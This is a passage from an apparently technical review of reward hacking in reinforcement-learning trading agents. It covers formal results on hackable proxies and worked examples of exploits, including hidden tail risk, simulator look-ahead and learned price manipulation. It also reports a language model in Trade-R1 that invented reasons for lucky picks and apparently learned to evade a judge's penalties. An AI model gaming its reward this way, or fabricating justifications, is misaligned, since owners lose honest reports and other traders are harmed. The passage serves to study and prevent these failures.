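In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the stopped car never arrived, so the average commute got longer. The change in behaviour came suddenly at a certain network size and was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

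Finer control and longer training also affected the true reward. In the traffic environment, agents with finer control over their acceleration scored about the same on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues still list that proxy as harmless, so the table may understate how often misweighting lowers the true reward.

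These agents were small by today's standards, and Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand, so the five failures in nine can't be used to estimate how often trading rewards fail. A trading agent that behaves well in tests after a short training run may game the same reward after a longer one, or with a larger network.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe however hard an agent optimises it. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, satisfies

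$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Their main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities. On that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

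Suppose the owner's objective weights profit and drawdown at (1, −1), but the reward weights them at (1, −0.5). A policy change that adds 3 points of profit and 4 points of drawdown raises the reward by 1 and lowers the objective by 1. The same conflict arises whenever the extra profit is between 0.5 and 1 times the extra drawdown. Weights of (2, −2) would remove the conflict, but only because they produce the same ranking of policies as the owner's objective.

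The agent must also be able to change its behaviour in a way that raises the proxy and lowers the real objective. If drawdown always rose by exactly half as much as profit, both weight vectors would rank every policy alike. Skalse and colleagues show that a stochastic agent usually has enough freedom to make such a change. Its expected total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. It can shift those frequencies in every direction the environment allows by slightly adjusting its action probabilities. Two linear functions that rank policies differently must disagree along at least one of those directions.

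The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It therefore covers a drawdown penalty only if the state includes the current drawdown, as with potential-based shaping. It does not cover ratios calculated over a whole trading record, such as the Sharpe ratio.

### Smaller sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues address the objection that a good learning algorithm won't produce most of these policies. They show that the result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets allow small adjustments in every direction.

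Finite sets of policies are different. For these, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor scores everything the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later added a missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The three policies used earlier to show what a weighted sum can reach give an example. The owner's objective is return minus average drawdown, and each proxy uses a different drawdown weight $w$:

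| Policy | Return | Average drawdown | Objective, $w = 1$ | Proxy, $w = 1.25$ | Proxy, $w = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | 3 | 2.75 | 2.7 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| C | 16% | 9% | 7 | 4.75 | 4.3 |

With $w = 1.25$, the proxy scores A and B equally but reverses no ranking, so it is unhackable. With $w = 1.3$, it ranks A above B and is therefore hackable, even though an agent that finds the best policy will still choose C. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, because a hackable proxy may never lead to actual hacking.

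A proxy with $w = 0.5$ ranks A, B and C as the owner does, but it can still misrank policies that choose among them at random. A policy that follows A with a probability of 70% and C otherwise scores 4.2 on the objective, more than B's 4, but 5.9 on the proxy, less than B's 6.5.

Agents like Saidd's, which never randomise after training, choose from a finite set of policies if the market is finite. That set can still be enormous. With ten actions in each of 20,000 situations, there are $10^{20{,}000}$ deterministic policies. The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's own reward may not be one.

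Even a perfect reward would not remove the problem, because the agent learns in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a matching result for two models of the same environment. Suppose the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, and the simulator doesn't rank policies exactly as the real market does. Then the simulator will rank some policy above another that scores higher in the real market, unless every policy scores the same in one of the two. For example, a simulator with slippage set too low could rank a fast-trading policy above a slow one that earns more in practice.

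The paper also calculates how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals. With rewards between 0 and 1 and Saidd's discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. To guarantee that no policy scores more than 1 point above another in the simulator but more than 1 point below it in the market, the simulator's probabilities for the next state can be wrong by at most about 0.01 percentage points. No market simulator is likely to be that accurate. This limit covers the worst case, though, and typical errors may do far less harm.

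### What happens to things the reward leaves out

The results so far show that the proxy and the real objective conflict somewhere, but not that an agent will move towards that conflict. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect that an agent will. In the paper's model, the owner cares about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources.

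If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

Suppose an owner has USD 100,000 to split between three uses: margin for trading, cash for withdrawals, and a reserve at a second broker in case the first fails. The value of each use is the square root of the amount allocated to it, in thousands of dollars, so each extra dollar adds less value than the last. The table starts from a cautious split and shows where a perfect optimiser would end up under each of three rewards.

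| Reward includes | Trading | Withdrawal cash | Second broker | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 10 | 45 | 45 | 16.6 |
| Trading only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Trading and withdrawal cash | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| All three | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 |

If the agent optimises the trading-only reward by taking money equally from the two reserves, the owner's value rises from 16.6 to 17.3, then falls to 10 as the agent continues. A designer who checked the agent early would see both the reward and the real objective improving.

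Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove, under stronger conditions, that the owner's loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, increasing any attribute must eventually become either impossible or not worth the resources it takes, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The argument also requires the attributes to compete for resources. If the owner wants a tidy log of trades and keeping one takes no resources from anything else, leaving it out of the reward does no harm.

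*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an older economic model of employees who neglect the work their employer doesn't measure. In the new model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality. A share $\lambda$ of its motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from goals it already shares with the owner. The agent therefore gives each unmeasured quality only $1 - \lambda$ times the weight the owner would, and puts too little effort into it. A trading agent that learns from reward alone is the limiting case, where $\lambda = 1$ and unmeasured qualities get no weight.

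Wang and Huang note that effort on a measured quality may also improve a related unmeasured one, so the unmeasured one is neglected less. For instance, a drawdown penalty may also leave more cash free for withdrawals.

### Whether more terms help

In the three-way split, adding withdrawal cash to the reward raised the final value from 10.0 to 14.1. The owner was still better off with the starting split, because the agent emptied the one reserve the reward left out. Only the complete reward improved on the starting split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a content-recommendation system with four attributes. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and the owner eventually lost in every case.

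An extra reward term closes the gap the designer had in mind, but the agent can then do harm through a gap nobody has identified. Wang and Huang compare the usual cycle of fixes to whack-a-mole, though this is an observation they did not test experimentally. A longer reward also has more weights that can be wrong. Saidd's eleven components cover many known trading faults, but none gives the agent a reason to keep a reserve at a second broker.

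*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) offers a better way to find the missing term. An agent is trained on the designer's reward, and a judge compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward that mainly lowers it for behaviour the judge disliked, and the cycle repeats. On benchmarks that Pan and colleagues introduced, this method worked at least as well as learning a whole reward from comparisons, and needed far fewer comparisons.

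The judge has to notice the fault, even though the designer doesn't have to name it in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the judge with a statistical model, presumably applied to the benchmark's true reward, which includes everything that matters. But an owner comparing two account records would see the drawdown and probably miss the missing reserve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies: stop the agent from changing the omitted attributes, or update the reward as conditions change. In the example, rewarding trading alone is correct until each use has USD 33,333, because before that point an extra dollar of margin is worth more to the owner than an extra dollar in either reserve. After that, the owner has to stop the agent or change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both remedies gives the best outcome in their model, but the owner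 has to know which attributes matter most at each stage.

### Proxies that correlate with the objective

A proxy that tracks the real objective most of the time can still be gamed. In most of the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated, often strongly, even when agents gamed the proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the reply more precise by stating where the correlation holds. It starts from a reference policy, such as a trading strategy the owner already uses. A proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. This definition excludes harmless reversals like those seen with $w = 1.3$.

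They then prove a lower bound on the true reward of a new policy $\pi$ compared with the reference $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_0, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi_0, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $J$ is now the discounted average reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the reference policy's. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the gain in the proxy exceeds the square-root term.

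The divergence grows quickly when the agent seeks out situations that were rare under the reference policy. If a situation takes up 1% of hours under the reference policy and 10% under the new one, and the rest shrink in proportion, $\chi^2$ is about 0.8. If the reference share is 0.1% instead of 1%, $\chi^2$ is about 9.8. If the situation never occurred under the reference policy, there is no guarantee. For example, a reference policy that never used leverage above 5 provides no evidence about how well the reward works at 20.

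Market noise makes the bound very hard to meet in trading. Suppose the designer estimates the correlation at 0.8 from realised hourly rewards. An improvement worth an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is only about 0.012 standard deviations per hour, so $\chi^2$ has to stay below about 0.0004. Being invested in 52% of hours instead of 50% would exceed that. A larger change might still improve the true objective, but this theorem would not guarantee it.

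Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, including three from Pan and colleagues. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without restriction led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. Penalising departures from the reference policy improved the true reward in all five, at least with the best settings.

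Since then, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, have derived a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. The new bound starts to guarantee an improvement at the same point as the earlier one, so the limit of 0.0004 in the trading example doesn't change. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the true reward, which an owner can't do.

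One version of their method closely matches a weighted trading reward. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known components with unknown weights, and trains the agent for the worst plausible weights. This worked well when the list of components was complete, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included components missing from training, so the method helps much more with wrong weights than with missing components. There is also no established way to choose $r$. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and chose values from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the environment.

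Limiting the agent's capability is another option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a weak enough agent can improve on the present situation even with a crude proxy, although a sufficiently capable agent would cause a disaster with the same proxy. The result doesn't specify a safe network size or training length for a trading agent.

The size of rare errors also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. If both follow normal distributions, the goal can keep rising as we select higher proxy scores. When the errors are independent of the goal and have half its variance, each extra point of proxy adds about 0.67 points to the goal. In another example, very large errors are much more common and tend to occur when the goal is low, so selecting higher scores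 drives the goal towards its minimum of zero.

The second example assumes that large errors in the proxy coincide with low values of the real objective, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. Designers of trading agents have some reason to worry about this case, because large market moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts. The agent that scores highest in a search over many may therefore have taken a hidden risk and been lucky.

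## How trading agents exploit gaps in the reward

The theory explains why an agent may raise its reward at the owner's expense, but a designer also has to recognise this in an account record. The table lists seven ways a trading agent can do this. Researchers have reported the last three in trained agents. The other four are based on arithmetic, the record of human fund managers, or known faults in simulators.

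| What the agent does | Gap it exploits | Sign in the record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a position to collect a bonus | The bonus pays for time, whatever the profit | Long holds, small positions, most of the reward from the bonus | Derived, with one loosely similar observation |
| Keeps losing positions open | Only realised profit counts | Many winning trades, growing unrealised losses | Derived |
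| Trades at prices it could not get | The simulator leaks later prices or fills orders too cheaply | Profit that vanishes with later or costlier fills | Known backtesting fault |
| Takes rare, very large losses | Risk terms measure only losses that have happened | Many small gains and almost no variation | Proved for the Sharpe ratio, derived for trained agents |
| Moves the price in its own favour | No term counts harm to others | Profit that depends on the agent's own effect on prices | Observed in a simulated market, cause uncertain |
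| Picks past winners and invents reasons | Only the outcome counts | Reasons that the news does not support | Observed in a language model |
| Stops trading | Penalties outweigh expected profit | Almost no trades | Observed, as the ablations showed |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. The first comes from a flawed reward, so the designer has to change what is rewarded. In the second, the agent exploits a bug or missing rule in its environment, which the designer has to fix. A missing trading cost can fit both kinds because the designer can add it to either the reward or the environment.

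### Collecting a holding bonus

Saidd's holding incentive, the bonus for keeping a profitable position open, has a weight of 0.03, but he doesn't give its size before weighting. Suppose it equals 1 at every step where it applies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a position that stayed profitable indefinitely would collect

$$0.03 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.03}{1 - 0.99} = 3.0$$

That is more than the penalty of 2.00 for a forced liquidation. Even if the agent were liquidated after collecting the bonus for 51 hours, the bonus would outweigh the penalty, before counting the trading loss, because discounting also shrinks the later penalty. With the reward clipped at −1, 29 hours would be enough, including the trading loss.

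The safest way for the agent to earn the bonus is to open a very small position, wait until it is well in profit, and hold it. A USD 1,000 position that has gained 2% has made USD 20. If the bonus doesn't depend on position size, the agent receives 0.03 every hour, the same reward as for a USD 3,000 profit on a USD 100,000 account.

Saidd's agent doesn't seem to have exploited the bonus. Over 20,000 hours the bonus could have totaled 600, while profit contributed only about 0.45, so an agent that had found the exploit would hardly have traded. The full-reward agent made 8,415 trades, or one every 2.4 hours. Either the component is much smaller than 1 or the agent didn't find the exploit.

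The closest observation is in *TradeR* (2021), where Suri, Shi and colleagues trained agents on one-minute data for 35 American stocks with five seeds. In one version, the reward at every step was the total profit since the start of the episode, so early profits were counted repeatedly. That agent often made an early profit and then stopped acting.

Stopping to collect the bonus wasn't the best policy, because later profits were still worth having. Rewarding the running total at each step multiplies the discounted value of any profit by about 100, whether the agent makes it early or late, except near the end of the episode. Suri and colleagues blame unstable learning, because the reward barely changed while the agent held. That seems right, and it makes the case more a failure to learn than an exploit. They don't say how often it happened.

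### Keeping losing positions open

A reward that counts only realised profit encourages an agent to hold losing positions and sell winning ones early. Discounting can make this incentive large. Suppose a position is down USD 5,000, each step is an hour, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the agent closes the position a day later at the same price, the loss counts as only USD 3,928 now. The agent would therefore accept an expected further loss of up to USD 1,364 over that day to delay closing.

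Likewise, an agent with an open gain of USD 5,000 should close it unless it expects to make at least another USD 1,364 by the next day. The agent therefore has a high share of winning trades, and it holds winners briefly and losers for a long time. Realised profit rises steadily while account value lags behind it. If the run ends without closing open positions, the losses on those positions never enter the reward.

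None of the experiments covered here shows a trained agent doing this, although the reward that encourages it is in use. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) rewarded a stock-trading agent with the dollar gain or loss realised when it closes a position, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The agent can observe whether its estimated loss exceeds a permitted maximum, so it has the information to cut losses, but the base reward gives it no extra reward for doing so. Nand and Guney also rewarded realised gains, but their profit-only market maker apparently avoided losses by barely trading.

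### Exploiting faults in the simulator

A simulator is part of what the agent optimises, so the agent treats an error in the simulator as an opportunity. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of automated investing, lists three shortcuts that an algorithm can learn:

- trading at a price that was not available at the time
- exploiting a reward scaled with statistics from future data
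- trading in a pattern that would have moved a real market

*Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) warns that a learning model will exploit any look-ahead, meaning information from after the moment of the trade, and then fail in live trading. The paper also acknowledges that its backtests make the results look too good because they assume no slippage, no effect on prices and instant fills at the quoted price.

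Large leaks are easy to notice, but small ones can produce results that look like a good strategy. Suppose hourly returns follow a normal distribution. If a leak lets an agent predict the direction of every hourly return, its annualised Sharpe ratio before costs would be about 108, which is too high to be believable. If the leak only raises the share of correct predictions from 50% to 51%, the Sharpe ratio would be about 1.3.

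Free fills make a small leak much more profitable. If the typical hourly move is 0.1%, predicting the direction correctly in 51% of hours earns about 0.0016% an hour before costs. The agent reverses its position in roughly half of all hours. At the example account's costs, each reversal costs 0.03% of the position, which averages 0.015% an hour. Realistic costs are therefore about nine times the earnings from the leak, and the strategy loses money.

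Saidd's next-hour fills prevent the most obvious look-ahead, but his reported results still contain a subtler leak. He scales the agent's inputs with statistics from all three years of training data and then evaluates on the same years. If a moving average of the price is low after scaling, it is low relative to the whole period, including the part the agent hasn't reached yet. This leak probably matters less than the 50 passes over the data, which let the agent memorise prices directly.

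A language model asked to trade on a date in 2020 may have been trained on text about what happened next, which creates look-ahead bias. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) studies this bias with an agent whose prompt gives it data for one stock on one date and tells it not to use knowledge of later events, though this instruction doesn't remove the knowledge. The paper also uses an automatic search to find instructions that activate each model's memory. Testing on dates after the model's training data ends is safer, but for a recent model that leaves only a few months to test on.

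### Hiding risk in rare large losses

Risk penalties are supposed to stop an agent from earning steady profits by taking a hidden risk, but they can encourage this if the loss from that risk hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a strategy gains 0.5% in a month with a probability of 99% and loses 60% otherwise. Its average monthly return is

$$0.99 \times 0.5\% - 0.01 \times 60\% = -0.105\%$$

The chance of going two years without a loss is $0.99^{24}$, or 79%. In that case the account grows by 12.7% with no volatility and no drawdown. A 95% chance of seeing even one loss would require about 25 years of data.

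The comparison is an ordinary strategy that earns 0.6% a month with a standard deviation of 3%. The reward is profit, minus 0.05 times the standard deviation, minus 0.2 times the average increase in drawdown for an account at its peak, with all figures in percent per month.

| | Hidden risk, no loss so far | Hidden risk, true average | Ordinary strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.50 | −0.105 | 0.60 |
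| Standard deviation | 0 | 6.02 | 3.00 |
| Increase in drawdown | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Reward | 0.50 | −0.53 | 0.27 |

The ordinary strategy earns more profit than the hidden-risk strategy, even in a record where the hidden risk happens not to cause a loss. Adding the two risk penalties makes the hidden-risk strategy score higher, because the penalties lower only the ordinary strategy's reward. Increasing the weight on risk widens the gap. Clipping can hide the loss when it occurs, but here the reward ranks the strategies wrongly even without clipping.

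This problem also arises with human fund managers. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) derived the strategy that gives a manager with no skill the highest possible Sharpe ratio. The manager sells insurance against extreme events, which means collecting regular premiums, giving up the largest gains, and occasionally suffering a crash.

In one example, a stock index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, with interest at 5%. Selling one kind of option against the index raises the ratio to 0.731, and using two kinds raises it to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. The improvement is modest because these are true ratios, which include crashes. Over a short record without a crash, the measured ratio can be far higher.

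Giving up large gains can raise the Sharpe ratio because the ratio treats them as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better. Buying that half and shorting the rest never produces a losing year, and the average annual return is about 64%. But when the strategy is spread across all industries, its Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 because the size of the gain varies from year to year.

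A manager can also game the ratio by changing risk partway through a record. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the excess return to aim for in the remaining period is

$$\bar x_f = \bar x_h\, \frac{1 + 1/S_h^2}{1 + 1/S_*^2}$$

where $\bar x_h$ and $S_h$ are the average excess return and Sharpe ratio so far, and $S_*$ is the best ratio available from now on. Take $S_*$ as 0.6 and past volatility as 15%. After an average excess return of 14%, the manager should aim for 8%. After a poor 2%, the target is 30%, which means running the account at a volatility of about 50%. If the average so far is negative, the formula no longer applies and the best choice is extreme leverage. An agent rewarded for the Sharpe ratio of a whole run, and able to observe its record so far, has the same incentive to gamble after bad results.

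*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* also finds that maximising the ratio changes how much risk a manager takes late in the period. It adds that judging managers on a short-horizon ratio harms investors with a longer horizon, even when the two horizons are fairly close. A trading reward based on the Sharpe ratio over a short rolling window has the same weakness.

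Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, seems to have used a similar strategy, relying partly on selling insurance against a fall in American shares. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* account of the fund, whose manager boasted in 1998 of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio. The fund reportedly promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly USD 43 million.

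An agent can produce this pattern without options. Suppose it bets 1 unit at even odds and doubles the bet after each loss, stopping after a win or six losses. It wins 1 unit with probability 63/64 and loses 63 units otherwise. The average gain is zero, but most records contain only wins. Martingale scaling in a currency account works much the same way.

Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that gaming can substantially raise popular measures even when trading costs are high. They also described a measure that a manager cannot game under certain conditions. With the risk-free rate at zero, it is

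$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1 + r_t)^{1-\rho}\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the return in period $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a period and $\rho$ sets how strongly the measure penalises risk. The power makes large losses count far more than gains of the same size. With $\rho = 3$ and the true probabilities, the hidden-risk strategy scores about −2.1% a month, much worse than its average return of −0.105%. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* confirms that the measure penalises this kind of risk, which volatility does not reflect.

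However, the measure uses the returns in the record, so the same strategy scores +0.5% a month on two years without a loss. "Manipulation-proof" means that a manager without skill can't raise the expected score, but a short record may still not reveal the risk. Rácz also calculates the doubt ratio in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*. This ratio flags results that imply an implausible attitude to risk.

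Performance pay is even harder to protect from gaming than performance measurement. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without skill can game any scheme that rewards good performance, even if it delays bonuses, takes them back or fines managers for poor results. Unlike a manager's employer, the designer of a trading agent can subtract the whole loss from the reward, but this works only if the loss occurs in the training data and the reward isn't clipped.

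### Learning to manipulate prices

Most simulators replay historical prices, so the agent's trades don't affect the market. The turnover-bonus agent that its designers called a manipulator traded in this kind of simulator. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, instead simulated a market in which each trade moves the price, and asked whether an agent could learn to profit from its own effect on the price.

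In the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues study, the price has no trend and the agent must start and end each 21-step episode holding nothing, so it can't earn an expected profit by predicting prices. But the lasting effect of a trade on the price is not proportional to the trade's size, so some sequences of trades are profitable on average purely because of the price changes they cause. The researchers prove that such sequences exist and call them price manipulation.

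Earlier studies left less for the agent to learn. One gave an agent ready-made honest and manipulative actions and let it learn when each was profitable. Another used a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies through selection and mutation, in an artificial market with trend-following traders.

The new agent observed only its holdings, the time and the price, and trained on 500 simulated episodes without being given a model of how trades affect prices. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a model-based method that used the correct equations but estimated their three parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They also optimised with the true parameters. They tested each strategy on 1,000 new episodes at three levels of volatility. The highest level came from real Microsoft share prices, and the others were about 18% and 12% of it.

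The table gives average profit per episode in ten-thousandths of a price unit. Results for the model-based method are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Method | High volatility | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters, full optimisation | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Trained agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |

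The agent's profit was statistically significant at medium and low volatility but not at high volatility. It beat the model-based method whenever both had the same amount of data. The model-based method probably made oversized trades because its estimates were bad. With 500 orders, its average losses were about 50 to 120 times the profit that full optimisation earned with the true parameters.

With ten times as much data, the model-based method earned more than the agent at low volatility. But its profit was significant in only 36% of the repetitions, and the agent earned more relative to the variation in its results, so the comparison is closer than Tsaknaki and colleagues imply by treating it as a win for the method. At medium volatility, the method's profit was significant in 5% of repetitions, about what chance alone would produce.

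The expected profit from a given sequence of trades is the same at every level of volatility, because the random price changes average out. Higher volatility makes the profitable trades harder to learn and the profit harder to detect. At the highest level, even the strategy with perfect knowledge would need more than 50,000 test episodes, not 1,000, to show a clear profit. An agent could therefore be manipulating prices in a realistic market without any visible gain in its account.

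Tsaknaki and colleagues define buying as a positive trade, but the reward printed in their paper adds the price times the amount traded, so the agent is rewarded for spending money. When they reversed the sign, the agent learned the mirror image of its strategy. Both strategies are equally profitable in this market, so the results don't depend on which one the agent learned.

Discounting may explain both versions. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving 100 units now and giving up 100 units 20 steps later is worth about 18 units. An agent rewarded for the cash value of each trade therefore has a reason to trade one way early and reverse late, even in a market where it can't move prices. If the code matches the printed formula, the agent may have reached a manipulative strategy without learning anything about its effect on prices. Training it in a market where price changes are proportional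 to trade size, which makes manipulation unprofitable, would distinguish between the explanations, but no such run is reported.

The cause hardly matters to an owner, because the strategy would harm other traders either way. None of Saidd's eleven components would discourage it directly, because they all measure the agent's own account or its own trading, and manipulation that earns a small, steady profit keeps volatility and drawdown low. A turnover penalty might make it unprofitable, but only by accident. *Learning Not to Spoof* explicitly accounts for manipulation by changing the reward for a profitable trade when a detector finds signs of spoofing in the agent's recent actions.

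The same behaviour could also exploit a fault in the simulator. If real prices don't respond to trades as the simulator assumes, the strategy fails in the market and loses the owner money. If they do, the strategy may work but be illegal.

### Lucky picks and invented reasons

In *Trade-R1*, Sun and colleagues rewarded a language model only for market returns, and it learned to favour recent winners and invent reasons for picking them. Ten-day returns depend heavily on luck, so a pick can earn a high reward whatever the model wrote to justify it.

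Their remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasoning too. Each day's input is about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A search step selects the passages most relevant to the chosen stocks, which reduces the input to about 10,000 tokens. A second language model, the judge, then reads these passages and scores whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three scores is $s$, a number between 0 and 1.

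Multiplying this score by the market return $r$ created a new exploit. When the return is negative, a lower score makes the product less negative, so bad reasoning reduces the penalty for a loss. With this reward, the average score was 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to evade penalties. The model writes its reasons before the return is known, so it could do this only if it had some idea which picks would lose. Alternatively, poor reasoning may simply have led to worse picks.

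They tested two other designs. The fixed version adds a bonus, giving a reward of $r + 2s$. The dynamic version changes the multiplier according to the sign of the return:

$$G(r, s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The table shows what each design pays for a gain or loss of 4, with returns in percent:

| Design | Gain, $s=0$ | Gain, $s=1$ | Loss, $s=0$ | Loss, $s=1$ |
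|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Simple product | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Fixed bonus | 4 | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| Dynamic | 2 | 6 | −8 | −4 |

In the fixed and dynamic designs, better reasoning raises the reward after both gains and losses. The results below are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations for the returns. All training used Chinese data.

| Model | Return, China | Hallucinated reasoning, China | Return, US | Hallucinated reasoning, US |
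|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 1.9% | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 6.9% |
| Return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 22.5% | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 14.1% |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.4% | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 9.2% |
| Dynamic | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.1% | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 8.0% |

On Chinese stocks, the check almost eliminated hallucinated reasoning without reducing returns. When the judge read the full input instead of using the search step, the dynamic version returned only 26.5% and hallucinated more often.

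The American results are much weaker. The untrained model had the highest return and the fewest hallucinations. The dynamic version, which Sun and colleagues present as the one that generalises best, beat the other trained models, but its lead over the return-only model was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Training with the check made the model's reasons fit the Chinese news better, but there is no evidence that it made the model invest better elsewhere.

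The dynamic reward also has a gap. Once the reasoning score is above 0.75, the reward favours volatile stocks, even those with no expected advantage over the market. After training, the model's average reasoning score on Chinese stocks was 0.97, so the formula multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by only 1.03. At that score, a stock that is equally likely to beat or trail the market by 2% earns an average reward of 0.44, while one that is equally likely to beat or trail it by 10% earns 2.2.

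It is unclear whether the model exploited this asymmetry. The dynamic version had the largest maximum drawdown on Chinese stocks, 12.0% against 9.8% for the untrained model, which would be consistent with exploitation. But the fixed-bonus version, which has no such asymmetry, was almost as high at 11.97%. Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a set number of steps, leaving open whether a longer run would teach the model to fool the judge.

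## Testing a trained agent for proxy gaming and limiting it

The easiest test for proxy gaming can be done without an agent. The designer scores a handful of account histories with the reward and checks whether the scores rank them in the same order as the owner would. Later tests look at what the agent does during and after training, and they take more work because each one needs training runs or unseen data.

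### Before training: ranking account histories

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists eight sanity checks for a reward. One is that when people agree that one record of behaviour is better than another, the reward should rank the two the same way. The paper treats a failure here as a definite fault, but treats some other failures, such as having two terms that measure the same outcome, only as warnings. On each of the first three checks, most or all of the self-driving rewards it reviewed failed.

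The ranking check works with invented histories as well as real ones. The table shows four possible years for an account that starts with USD 100,000. The last column is the sum of every daily increase in drawdown, including small falls that the account soon recovered from.

| History | Final value (USD) | Largest drawdown | Sum of increases in drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 110,000 | 2% | 0.25 |
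| Plunge | 120,000 | 45% | 1.25 |
| Choppy | 106,000 | 3% | 0.80 |
| Cash | 100,000 | 0% | 0 |

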